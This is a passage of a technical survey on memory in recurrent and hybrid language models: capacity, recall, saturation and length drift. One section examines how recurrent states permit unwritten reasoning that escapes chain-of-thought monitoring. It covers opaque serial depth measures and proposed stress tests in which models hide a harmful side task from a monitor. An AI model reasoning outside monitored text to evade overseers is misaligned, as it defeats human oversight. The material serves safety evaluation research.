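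Because real predictors are imperfect, a positive gap may mean either that the state has lost the information or that it holds the information in a form the state-only predictor could not decode. A stronger predictor on the state helps to separate the two. A gap near zero may only mean that the predictor that also receives the history failed to use it, so the tester should first confirm that the history alone predicts the target well. It also helps to repeat the comparison with the history of a different text. Any gain that remains after the swap comes from the larger predictor or from regularities in the data set, not from information the state has lost.

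## How much unwritten reasoning a recurrent state allows

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers read this text for signs of misbehaviour, often with the help of another model. A recurrent state carries information from one token to the next without putting it into words. If a model could also work through a long problem inside its state, the overseers would see only the result.

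### Why overseers want reasoning in text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish a model's propensity to think out loud from its need to do so. The need is more dependable because it comes from the architecture, whereas training may weaken the propensity and a model may learn that someone is reading its reasoning.

In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never down. Suppose a 48-layer model computes an intermediate result at layer 40 on token 100. Later tokens can read that result through the KV cache, but only from layer 41 upwards, which leaves eight layers to build on it. To use the result from layer 1 again, the model has to write it as a token and read it back. Any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve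 Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that written steps let a transformer do serial computation that it otherwise can't, especially when it has few layers.

People can usually understand a model's written reasoning because the model learned to write from human writing. Korbak and colleagues say that monitoring this reasoning could still miss misbehavior, because a model might write down harmless steps and keep the incriminating ones in its activations, and because some dangerous actions need little reasoning. They also list new architectures that reason in internal vectors as a threat to monitoring.

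The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, issued advice based on this argument in January 2026. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight into a model's reasoning, though other considerations may override this preference. The brief names transformers and mixture-of-experts models as architectures that meet this condition and does not discuss recurrent hybrids. Whether a hybrid meets it depends on how much serial computation its recurrent layers add.

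### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a way to count this. They treat the model as a circuit of simple gates that each take at most two numbers, and they mark the points that people can read, such as the written tokens. For the function $f$ that leads from readable inputs to the next readable output, the depth is

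$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{C\ \text{computes}\ f}\;\; \max_{P\ \text{in}\ C}\; \text{length}(P)$$

where $C$ is a circuit and $P$ a path through it. The opaque serial depth is the largest such value for any readable output. Operations that can run side by side add nothing. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only 3, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair.

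Taking the minimum over circuits makes the measure independent of how the software runs the model. The circuit must be a reasonable size, because an enormous lookup table could give almost any function a small depth. Nobody can find the true minimum for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google transformer, and 11,662 for the 27B version.

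*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the measure more specific. It allows each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values and caps the circuit at $10^{26}$ gates. It counts output as readable only if the model learned to produce it from material that people understand, uses only symbols whose meaning comes from that training, and has not been retrained to use those symbols as a code for another kind of data.

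They call the result NLS depth, and their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954. This is less than half of Google DeepMind's figure for the same model, so comparing two models makes sense only if both were counted the same way.

### The formula for a standard transformer

For a transformer with full attention in every layer, Sheffield and colleagues give a rough formula:

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 T\rceil + 17\big)$$

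Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $T$ the length of the sequence, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from summing about $d$ terms in a matrix multiplication and $T$ terms, one per token, in attention. The 17 consists of 7 levels for heads of width 128, 2 for a feed-forward layer four times as wide as the residual stream, and 8 for smaller operations.

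A model with 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and a length of 262,144 tokens has

$$48 \times (4\times 12 + 18 + 17) = 48 \times 83 = 3{,}984$$

The depth depends little on sequence length. Quadrupling the number of tokens raises it only to 4,080, whereas doubling the number of layers would double it. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 that the team found by going through the model gate by gate.

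If the model reasons in text, its depth stays at 3,984 however much it writes, because every written token ends the opaque path. Other designs remove that limit:

| Version of the example model | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Reasons in text | 3,984 |
| Runs through all its layers twice for each token | 7,968 |
| Reasons for 1,000 steps by feeding its last hidden vector back into its first layer | 3,984,000 |

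By the Redwood team's count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

A design can also create such a loop by accident. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, considers a model that runs its layers up to ten times per token and reuses cache slots to save memory. If the sixth pass overwrites the first pass's slot, the first pass at a later token can read a result from the sixth pass at an earlier token. The depth of unwritten computation then grows with the length of the text, and the written tokens could be filler.

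The recurrent layers in current hybrids don't have this loop. Layer 20, for example, passes its state to itself at the next token and its output only to the layers above. Anyone assessing a new kind of memory should therefore check which layer writes to it and which reads it.

### Linear and nonlinear updates

A recurrent layer adds a path from each state to the next. When a model generates text, its software performs the updates one after another, so the state at token 262,144 results from 262,144 successive updates. For a general recurrent network with activations of width $D$, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a depth that grows as $(L+T)\log D$, compared with $L(\log T + \log D)$ for a transformer, so depth grows linearly with the length $T$ instead of logarithmically.

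Linear layers avoid most of this because their updates can be merged in pairs, which is also how they train in parallel. Merging all 262,144 updates this way takes 18 rounds. If one number gates each state entry, as in Mamba, each merge takes two levels, a multiplication and then an addition, so the whole text takes 36 levels.

The delta rule needs more levels because its updates multiply the state by a matrix. For a 128 × 128 state, each merge takes nine levels, one for the products and eight to add up 129 terms, so 18 rounds take 162 levels. That is about twice the 83 levels of a complete layer in the example transformer, and about 1/1,600 of 262,144. A more efficient circuit might need fewer.

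Merrill, Jiang and colleagues proved general versions of these bounds in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026). Every linear recurrent network can be computed by circuits whose depth grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the length. Between 64,000 and a million tokens, the logarithm is 16 to 20 and the extra factor is about 3. For nonlinear networks, the depth probably has to grow at least as fast as the square of the logarithm, which is 256 to 400 at these lengths.

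Even that squared bound may be too optimistic for a real nonlinear network. The standard way to reach it needs a circuit whose size grows with the number of possible states. For a state of thousands of numbers, that circuit would far exceed Redwood's limit of $10^{26}$ gates, so depth proportional to length is the more realistic figure.

The difference also appeared in small trained networks. In one task, a network reads a list of links, such as 3 to 7 and 7 to 12, and must determine whether the path from a given start reaches a given target. Each point has at most one outgoing link, and the links come in order, so the network needs to keep track of only the path's current endpoint. The team trained networks on up to 100 points and tested them on up to 300. All of them did well at the trained sizes, but with more points the transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 (another linear design) became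 much less accurate, while the nonlinear network stayed almost perfect. It had learned to carry out a long chain of dependent steps in its state without writing any of them down.

### How the Redwood team rates Gated DeltaNet and Kimi K3

Sheffield and colleagues class both Mamba and delta-rule layers as designs that raise depth moderately. They keep this classification even when the software runs the layers one token at a time, because an equivalent parallel computation exists. They describe the delta rule's overhead as worse than Mamba's, but not by much.

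Kimi K3, with its 69 KDA layers, has a much higher depth per layer than standard transformers. The team calls this "somewhat concerning from a monitorability perspective", though probably less so than if Moonshot AI had reached the same depth by adding layers. This judgement is about the architecture and doesn't rest on tests of K3's behaviour. But even a modest increase in depth is large by historical standards. If current trends continue, the team expects the depth of ordinary transformers to grow by about 22% a year, doubling in three to four years.

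The depth count can also mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no delta-rule layers, but its depth is unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation procedures of about 100 steps each, which add up to about 12,200 levels. Each procedure takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't carry out any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it. K3 is a harder case because its recurrent layers use learned parameters and handle large states.

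### Storage and reasoning

A state that nobody can read may do no more than store information. Reasoning requires more, because each step has to use the result of the step before. If a model keeps a defendant's name in its state for 10,000 tokens, the name goes through 10,000 updates, but the model has not drawn any conclusion from it. Transformers also store unreadable information, in their KV caches.

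State tracking is a simple test of this ability. If five objects are hidden under five cups and the cups are swapped many times, working out where each object ends up requires applying every swap to the result of the earlier ones. Following a chess game or the variables in a program can require the same skill. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that, given a standard conjecture in complexity theory, neither Mamba-style models nor transformers can solve this problem at every sequence length, although classical nonlinear recurrent networks can. The researchers also found that Mamba-style models struggled with state tracking in experiments, and concluded that the "state" in these models is an illusion.

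Mamba's gate scales each state entry separately, so it can shrink two entries but can't swap them. For less demanding kinds of tracking, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) found in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* that state-space models and transformers have overlapping but distinct strengths.

The delta rule can escape the limit. Take the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt 2$ and a new value of zero. If the erasing strength $\beta$ can reach 2, as in Olmo Hybrid, the update multiplies the state by

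$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $\beta = 2$, a delta-rule update can swap two values in a row, turning (7, 3) into (3, 7), and a series of these updates can follow any shuffle. With $\beta = 1$, the same key turns (7, 3) into (5, 5), and the original order can no longer be recovered from the state. *The Illusion of State* is therefore good evidence that Mamba layers add little unwritten reasoning of this kind, but it does not cover delta-rule layers whose $\beta$ can go above 1.

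A model may have this ability without learning to use it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts problems by the hardest update they contain. A program may set a variable only once, overwrite it with a new value, change it using its own old value (as in $x = x + 5$), or swap it with another variable. The team trained 275-million-parameter models on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000.

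Gated DeltaNet stayed accurate at all lengths on the first three kinds of problem. On problems with swaps, it stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length when $\beta$ could reach 2, but failed on anything longer than the training length when $\beta$ was limited to 1. The transformers did not fully learn the swap problems even at training lengths.

Ordinary pretraining did not produce the same skill. The team also tested Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, the closely matched pair from the first section, by asking them to choose among five possible final states. Both reached only about 90% on problems that overwrite variables and were at chance on swaps at every length. Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers could in principle do this tracking, but the model had not learned it in a form the test could detect. The directly trained models show that suitable training can teach it, so a result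 for one checkpoint may not hold after further training.

### What depth leaves out

NLS depth measures how much serial computation an architecture permits between readable tokens. It does not measure how much of that capacity a model uses, or whether its written reasoning is honest. Reinforcement learning can make a chain of thought illegible without changing the NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues based the measure on the architecture so that a company can calculate it before training a model.

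OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to interpret a depth figure. Its chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The Redwood team considers greater depth a possible contributor but calls the cause unclear. If depth was the main cause, fairly small increases in it can substantially reduce monitorability; otherwise, a company could keep depth low and still lose much of the value of monitoring.

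### What would show that a recurrent model reasons more without text

Greater depth, better recall over long texts or a probe that finds a plan in the state would not be enough to show that a model does unwritten reasoning in its recurrent state. Depth concerns what reasoning is possible, while better recall and the probe's finding may reflect storage. The hybrid model tested by Rawat and colleagues coped better with long chains of updates, but it was reasoning in text, so that result does not settle the question either.

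Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing what a model can do without a chain of thought with what it can do overall. A new architecture deserves suspicion if it improves performance without a chain of thought more than its overall gain would predict. For recurrent layers, the clearest comparison would use a matched pair such as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. Testers could give both models problems with an adjustable number of dependent steps, forbid written reasoning, and record how many steps each can manage.

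Such scores depend heavily on how testers draw out the ability. Redwood Research points out that a model may score badly because it doesn't use its full ability without a chain of thought, while heavy fine-tuning may give it skills it didn't have before. Testers should therefore give the two models the same fine-tuning and report the scores from before and after it.

Another experiment, proposed by Korbak and colleagues, is to alter the chain of thought a model has written and check whether its answer changes. If a hybrid still solves long problems after testers replace its written steps with filler, while its transformer counterpart fails, some of the hybrid's reasoning must happen outside the text. To test whether it happens in the recurrent state, testers can swap in the state from a run with a different intermediate result and leave the tokens and the KV cache unchanged. If it does, the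 answer should change to match the swapped-in state.

Stress tests would provide the most direct evidence about oversight. In the Redwood Research proposal, a model tries to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. Testers begin with a simple instruction, then optimise the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to hide what it is doing. If the hybrid completes more side tasks undetected than a matched transformer after the same preparation, its architecture has made monitoring harder in practice. Under the proposal, outside experts would also see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, including on the company's unreleased internal prototypes.

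## Testing whether the state is saturated

A recurrent state is saturated when it can't store new content without damaging what it already holds. The damage comes from overlap between keys and can occur even in a memory of two numbers.

Suppose the memory stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0), then 2 under (0, 1), then 5 under (0.6, 0.8). The third key overlaps with both others. The additive rule multiplies each key by its value and sums the results, which gives the state (4, 6). The delta rule reaches (1, 2) after two writes. Reading that state with the third key gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 2.8 less than 5, so the rule adds 2.8 times the key and ends at (2.68, 4.24).

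| Key | Value written | Additive rule returns | Delta rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 2.68 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 6 | 4.24 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 7.2 | 5 |

After the delta rule update, the state returns the newest value correctly but no longer returns either of the two older ones correctly. No update rule could make all three correct, because only the state (1, 2) returns the first two values correctly, and it returns 2.2 for the third.

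*Integral DeltaNet* (2026) proves a similar result for yes-or-no answers. In its example, the first key is the sum of the other two, so its score is the sum of their scores. If both of the other keys give "yes", the first cannot give "no". When the correct answers are "no", "yes" and "yes", Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet therefore all get at least one wrong, whatever their gates do. More generally, *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) describes how each of the other stored values leaks into a read in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the one being read. Because these leaks add up gradually, a real layer has no sharp point at which it becomes full.

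### Recall against the number of stored items

The most direct test is to give the model increasingly long lists of key-value pairs and ask it to recall the values. Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) is a version of this test that asks several questions per text. The tester plots accuracy against the number of pairs.

The test needs a control, because a model may fail for reasons other than memory. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a full-attention model, which scored at least 99.9% in every setting. For the recurrent models, it reports the smallest state dimension that reaches 90% accuracy at each number of pairs. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) adds a check against lucky guesses by shuffling the values among the keys and scoring the model against the old pairing. A model that looks values up returns the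 new values, so its score against the old pairing falls to chance.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured this curve for small models with states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, and with a vocabulary of 32,768, about one for every 36. Accuracy declined smoothly as the lists grew. At a fixed state size, the number of parameters and the layout of the heads made little difference.

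They then predicted that one layer with the state size of their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs, and trained single layers to test this. When a context of 16,000 tokens contained 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

Ordinary language-model training does not bring out this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on web text. The softmax-attention model learned to copy from its context, but a representative linear-attention model did not do so reliably until they fine-tuned it on copying. One likely reason is that only 1.7% of tokens in their text completed a rare word pair from earlier in the same context, so recall would have done little to lower the training loss. In the last fifth of training, they repeated sentences in the text and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context.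 The linear-attention model's recall over long distances then caught up with that of the normally trained softmax model. They did not change the state size or the amount of training text, and general language modelling became slightly worse.

A pretrained model's recall curve therefore measures what the model has learned to store and look up. To find out what the state could hold, a tester has to fine-tune the model on recall and then measure again.

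The wording of the question also changes the score. In one test, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a document and checked whether the model gave the replacement. A model with KDA layers did so in 14.4% of cases when given the original question, and in 60.3% when given the four words just before the answer in the document. For a softmax model, the rate rose from 16.4% to 73.8%. A tester should therefore try an exact cue before concluding that the state has lost a fact.

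Boesch and Wee found a failure even less related to capacity. Their small recurrent models could recall 32 pairs, and got worse gradually as the load rose. But when the models had to find one of only 4 pairs after a stretch of distracting tokens, they did no better than chance, even in sequences of 64 tokens. Four pairs can't have filled a state that holds 32. A training schedule that slowly increased the distance between the pairs and the question raised one otherwise unchanged model from 2.1% to 100%. Training succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with the schedule and 1 of 10 without it.

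Two layers with states of the same size can have very different recall. Adding a short convolution, which does not enlarge the recurrent state, raised a gated delta-rule layer's recall from 52% to 98% on 32 pairs. With a better learning rate, the layer without the convolution reached 87%, so much of the difference came from how easily the layer learns. All of these results come from toy models, and the size of the effects may differ in large ones.

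### Retention of the first token

The results of recall tests depend on how the model handles the question. A tester can also compute the first token's retention in each head directly from the gates, as the product of that head's keep factors after that token.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, did this for a Mamba-2 with 370 million parameters and a training length of 8,000 tokens. In three of the eight heads they plotted from one layer, the first token still had more than 99.7% of its strength after 8,000 tokens, which requires an average keep factor above 0.9999996.

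This did no visible harm up to the training length. All but the smallest Mamba-2 models could almost always find a five-digit passkey in up to 8,000 tokens of filler. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey was near the end. If old tokens had just been fading, the models should have been able to read the last few thousand tokens at any length. Chen and colleagues concluded that the old tokens were still in the state and interfered with the new ones. The over-retention account, in which a recurrent model fails on long inputs because it can't forget, comes from this conclusion.

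Their explanation is that the state was too large for the training texts. If everything in an 8,000-token text fits in the state, the model can reach a low loss without learning what to drop. They tested this by training a model from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens. As training went on, its recall improved within 512 tokens and got worse beyond that, so the model was losing its initial ability to forget.

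High retention alone does not show that a state is full. A head can keep its first token at full strength and still have plenty of room if later tokens write little. In delta-rule layers, every write also erases part of the state, so the product of the gates gives only an upper limit on retention.

### Effective rank by head

A state matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The rank is the number of directions with a strength above zero. In practice rounding makes nearly all of them slightly positive, so testers count only those above a threshold. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, define the effective rank as

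$$\mathrm{rank}_{\text{eff}}(S) = \#\{\, i : \sigma_i > \epsilon\,\sigma_1 \,\}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. They also prove a bound for linear attention and DeltaNet. Each token changes the state by one key-value product, which has a single direction, so the rank can rise by at most one per token. For a $d \times d$ state that starts empty,

$$\mathrm{rank}(S_t) \le \min(t, d)$$

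A head with $d = 128$ can reach its limit at token 128, very early in a long context. After that, every new key is a mixture of keys already in use, like the third key in the two-number memory, so a new write has to disturb something already stored.

The effective rank depends heavily on how it is defined. For singular values of 10, 3, 0.5 and 0.0005, it is 3 with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ and 2 with $\epsilon = 0.1$. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) uses "effective rank" for the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, which gives 1.09. Numerical precision also affects the result. If a state has only one real direction, rounding it to a 16-bit format such as bfloat16 can alone push dozens of others above a threshold of $10^{-4}$, so the tester should save states in 32-bit form.

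Sun and colleagues tracked the effective rank of every recurrent head in Qwen3-Next, a 48-layer hybrid model. The heads fell into two groups of about equal size, scattered across the layers. High-rank heads rose quickly to the bound and stayed there, while low-rank heads stayed near zero. In most layers, the ordering of heads by rank barely changed over a text, with correlations above 0.9 between early and late tokens. The ordering also stayed the same across encyclopaedia text, code and mathematics papers.

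When the model read repetitive input, such as loops of rare characters or common numbers, the effective rank dropped well below its usual level and oscillated in time with the loop. This makes sense because the model keeps writing under similar keys as the text repeats. A low rank may therefore reflect repetitive text rather than a fault in the memory.

It would be natural to assume that the high-rank heads hold most of what the model knows about the text. The team checked by removing each group:

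| Qwen3-Next version | Heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Needle in a haystack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | 75.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Instruct | High-rank | 68.8 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Instruct | Low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 46.9 |
| Thinking | None | 78.1 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Thinking | High-rank | 65.6 | 90.6 | 62.5 |
| Thinking | Low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 43.8 |

The first two tests are mathematics problems, and the third, the needle test, asks for one fact hidden in a long text. Removing low-rank heads did far more damage on most tests than removing high-rank ones, so a head with a full-rank state isn't necessarily important. Sun and colleagues call the high-rank heads redundant and suggest that they store every token indiscriminately and fill up with noise. But the Thinking version lost 28 points on the needle test without them, so the figures don't support that as a general rule. Every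 score in the table is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests about 32 questions per test. The drop from 93.8 to 90.6 would then be one question, and the drop from 90.6 to 62.5 would be nine.

Nazari and Rusch tested the same question by removing half of the key dimensions from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, which made its state smaller, and then retraining it briefly. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell slightly, from 16.8 to 16.3, possibly because of the extra training. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, perplexity rose from 9.7 to 12.0. The needle score fell from 81.3 to 61.9. Removing half of the state barely affected the prediction of ordinary text but clearly hurt recall, so perplexity on ordinary text is again a poor measure of the memory.

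Halving the recurrent states in the hybrid Qwen3.5 9B left its needle score at 100, presumably because its attention layers can find the needle in their cache. A hybrid can therefore pass a needle test even when its recurrent state is badly saturated, so testing that state requires measurements inside the recurrent layers.

### Loss after forced forgetting

If old content is crowding out new content, erasing some of the old content should improve the model's predictions. This works in the two-number memory, where subtracting the first two writes from the additive state leaves (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4). The reduced state returns exactly 5 for the newest key, while the full state returned 7.2.

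Chen and colleagues tried this on Mamba-2 in two ways, without retraining it. In one, they multiplied every keep factor by 0.9999 and every write vector by 0.75. The 0.9999 multiplier alone cuts the first token to 44% of its strength after 8,192 tokens and to 4% after 32,768.

The other way was a sliding window, which removes everything older than the last $r$ tokens:

$$h_t^{(r)} = h_t - \alpha_{t-r+1:t}\; h_{t-r}$$

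Here $h_{t-r}$ is a saved copy of the state from $r$ tokens ago, and $\alpha_{t-r+1:t}$ is the fraction of it that remains. The subtraction leaves what the layer would have stored if it had started empty $r$ tokens ago. In a delta-rule layer, each write erases along its own key, so the tester has to multiply the saved state by the product of all the update matrices from the last $r$ tokens instead of by a single fraction.

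Both interventions reduced the rise in loss beyond the training length. The multipliers also made predictions worse on short inputs, because they weaken every write. The window doesn't make predictions worse until the text is longer than the window, so it is the better test of saturation.

A lower loss after forced forgetting is good evidence that old content was doing harm, but it doesn't show how. Forgetting also keeps the state closer to the states that occurred in training, so it would help just as much if the model was failing because its state had become unlike them.

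### How long the training texts must be

Chen and colleagues also measured how long the training texts must be before a model learns to forget by itself. A model passed if its loss on inputs of a million tokens never went above twice its highest loss within the training length. They compared this minimum training length with the longest context in which a model finds the passkey at least 95% of the time. With the state size $N$ in millions of numbers and the lengths in thousands of tokens, their fitted curves are

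$$T_{\text{forget}} = 5.172\,N - 4.469, \qquad T_{\text{recall}} = 4.756\,(1.365^{N} - 1) - 0.742$$

The 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 has a state of 12.9 million numbers. The formulas give a minimum training length of about 62,000 tokens and a maximum passkey recall length of about 258,000 tokens.

One curve is linear and the other is exponential because the two kinds of text fill the state differently. Varied text keeps adding information, so the load grows with length. The filler in the passkey test repeats the same few sentences, so the state has to hold little more than the five-digit passkey, however long the text is. A perfect passkey score at 256,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a contract or code base of that length. The exponential curve is also a poor guide to larger models, because its three constants were fitted to at most six model sizes.

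Later work has changed parts of this account. A large state is not a problem in itself, as Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *StateX*, showed by enlarging the states of two pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters. They made the state four times larger in four layers of each, then trained the models on 10 billion more tokens in sequences of 64,000. The comparison models had the same extra training with their original states:

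| Model and task | State | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention, passkey in repeated text | Original | 74% | 41% | 13% | 1% |
| Gated linear attention, passkey in repeated text | Enlarged | 93% | 77% | 34% | 6% |
| Mamba-2, seven-digit number in essays | Original | 83% | 43% | 30% | 9% |
| Mamba-2, seven-digit number in essays | Enlarged | 94% | 61% | 32% | 9% |

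State size was clearly one of the limits at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens Mamba-2 gained nothing from a larger state, so something else limited it. Enlarging too many layers made both models much worse, probably because the new weights in those layers were not trained enough.

If the line relating minimum training length to state size extends to 25 million numbers, the size of the original Mamba-2's state in this experiment, the model would need training texts of about 125,000 tokens to learn to forget. Shen and colleagues used texts half that long and the larger state still helped, which suggests that a model can improve its recall without having learned to forget.

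The newer recall studies also attribute some of the failures to training rather than to the state. Boesch and Wee's models failed at 4 pairs without filling their state, and Lindqvist and Orvieto's left capacity unused. Chen and colleagues derived their two formulas for Mamba-2 and left out Gated DeltaNet because it does more than fade old content, so the formulas do not establish a safe training length for a current Qwen or Kimi model.

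### When the state has room and retrieval still fails

The usual explanation for poor retrieval in Mamba is that the model has to store everything before it reads the question. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) removes this need by putting the question first. The model reads a name, then a phonebook, and has to return that person's ten-digit number. Ten digits are about 33 bits, and each layer of the paper's larger model has a state of just over a million numbers.

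In two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. When the word "target" was placed before the entry the model needed, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks more than doubled, and accuracy declined much more slowly with length. The word adds at most two tokens and no new information, since the model already knows the name.

To find out where the information was lost, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions. They then trained a linear probe on each layer's state, taken after the model had read the right entry, to identify that entry's profession. With the flag, the probes were more accurate and worked from much earlier layers. Without the flag, the model therefore failed mainly at getting the answer into the state and keeping it there. If it had failed mainly at reading the state at the end, the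 probes should have done about equally well with and without the flag.

The next experiment tested whether the step size $\Delta$, which sets how strongly a token writes to the state in Mamba, caused the difference in accuracy. The team recorded the step sizes for the ten digits of the correct number in the flagged version and used them for the same digits in the unflagged version. Accuracy rose nearly to the flagged level. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the flagged version to the unflagged level. Multiplying the step sizes of those ten tokens by a large enough constant gave almost perfect accuracy, and shrinking them brought it close to zero.

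A stronger write would also help an item stand out in a crowded state, so the scaling result alone doesn't rule out interference. But the team changed only the ten target tokens and left the other phonebook entries as the model had written them. The state could hold the answer alongside those entries once the answer was written strongly enough.

A Mamba layer computes the step size $\Delta$ from the current token's vector alone, so it can write a digit more strongly only if that vector already indicates that the digit matters. With the flag, probes trained to tell the right entry from the others could do so from the token's vector after one or two layers. Without it, they needed nearly ten. The difference became readable in the step sizes only several layers later. Yet most of the gain from replacing step sizes came from the early and middle layers. Some of the layers that matter most for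 storing the number therefore have to act before the token's vector shows which number is needed, which would explain why the model writes the right one so weakly.

The evidence comes from two Mamba-2 models and one artificial task. The delay may be smaller in a hybrid, where an early attention layer can compare each name with the question directly, but the experiments did not include one.

### Telling a full state from a missed write

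The remedy for a full state is a larger state, better forgetting or shorter inputs, whereas a missed write requires different training or a clearer prompt. Both problems can occur together, because a model that can't recognise irrelevant entries will write them too and fill its state.

The table shows the results to expect when only one of them is present. The missed-write entries for the early question, the marked item and the strengthened write match what Yarden and colleagues observed. The full-state entries in those rows are predictions based on how interference works. Nobody has yet run all the tests on one model.

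| Test | Full state | Missed write |
|---|---|---|
| Add more items and ask for all of them | Recall starts high and declines gradually | Recall can be poor with only a few items |
| Put the question before the text | Recall improves greatly, because the model can drop the rest | Recall still falls as the text grows |
| Mark the needed item, with the question first | Little further gain | Large gain |
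| Probe the state just after the item, then again later | The item is readable at first and fades as others arrive | The item is hard to read from the start |
| Strengthen the write for that item | The item returns, but recall of others suffers | The item returns at little cost to others |
| Remove old content from the state | Recall of recent items improves | Little change |
| Fine-tune on recall with the same state size | Recall levels off near the state's capacity | Recall can rise a great deal |
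| Enlarge the state and retrain in the same way | More items fit | Little change |

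## Testing for drift beyond the training length

A recurrent model can fail on a long input even when its state has spare capacity, because the values in the state have moved outside the range they had in training. The text itself may be ordinary, but the state combines thousands of tokens, and the combination can be unlike any in training.

In a simple example, the memory is a single number that is multiplied by a keep factor and then increased by 1 at every token. With a keep factor of 0.99, the state settles at 100 within about 500 tokens. With a keep factor of 0.9999, it would settle at 10,000 but takes tens of thousands of tokens to get close. It reaches 1,852 after 2,048 tokens and 5,592 after 8,192. If no training text had more than 2,048 tokens, the rest of the model was never trained on a value above 1,852. In a real layer, the writes differ in sign and direction and partly cancel,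 so the growth is slower and less regular.

### Plotting loss by position

The basic test is to run the model on many sequences much longer than the training length and average the loss at each position across sequences. The exponential of this average is the perplexity at that position. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, use this curve to define length generalization. They find the position within the training length where perplexity is lowest, and say the model generalizes to length $T$ if perplexity never rises above that minimum between that position and $T$. Almost no measured curve would strictly meet this definition, because random noise will push some later point above the minimum. A tester should therefore average over neighbouring positions and set a tolerance beforehand.

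Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, describe a procedure that others can copy. The median document in their test set, the Pile, has 438 tokens, so they shuffled the documents and joined them, with an end marker after each. They cut the result into 256 sequences of 131,072 tokens, 64 times the models' training length of 2,048. Another 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens reduced noise in the early part of the curve. Each run started from a zero state and continued without interruption to the end of the sequence.

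Perplexity rose beyond the training length in all six Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models tested, and in three of them it rose by orders of magnitude. Mamba-3 did much better. Its perplexity was 8% to 12% higher in the second half of the long sequences than between positions 1,024 and 2,047, a difference too small to distinguish from noise with 256 sequences. *Mamba-3* (2026) also reports that its 1.5-billion-parameter model handles long inputs on which Mamba-2 falters.

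Some recurrent models do not fail soon after their training length. In *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026), every recurrent model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens, had lower perplexity with a context limit of 32,000 tokens than with one of 4,000. These figures are averages for each context limit, so they could hide a small rise in perplexity at the latest positions.

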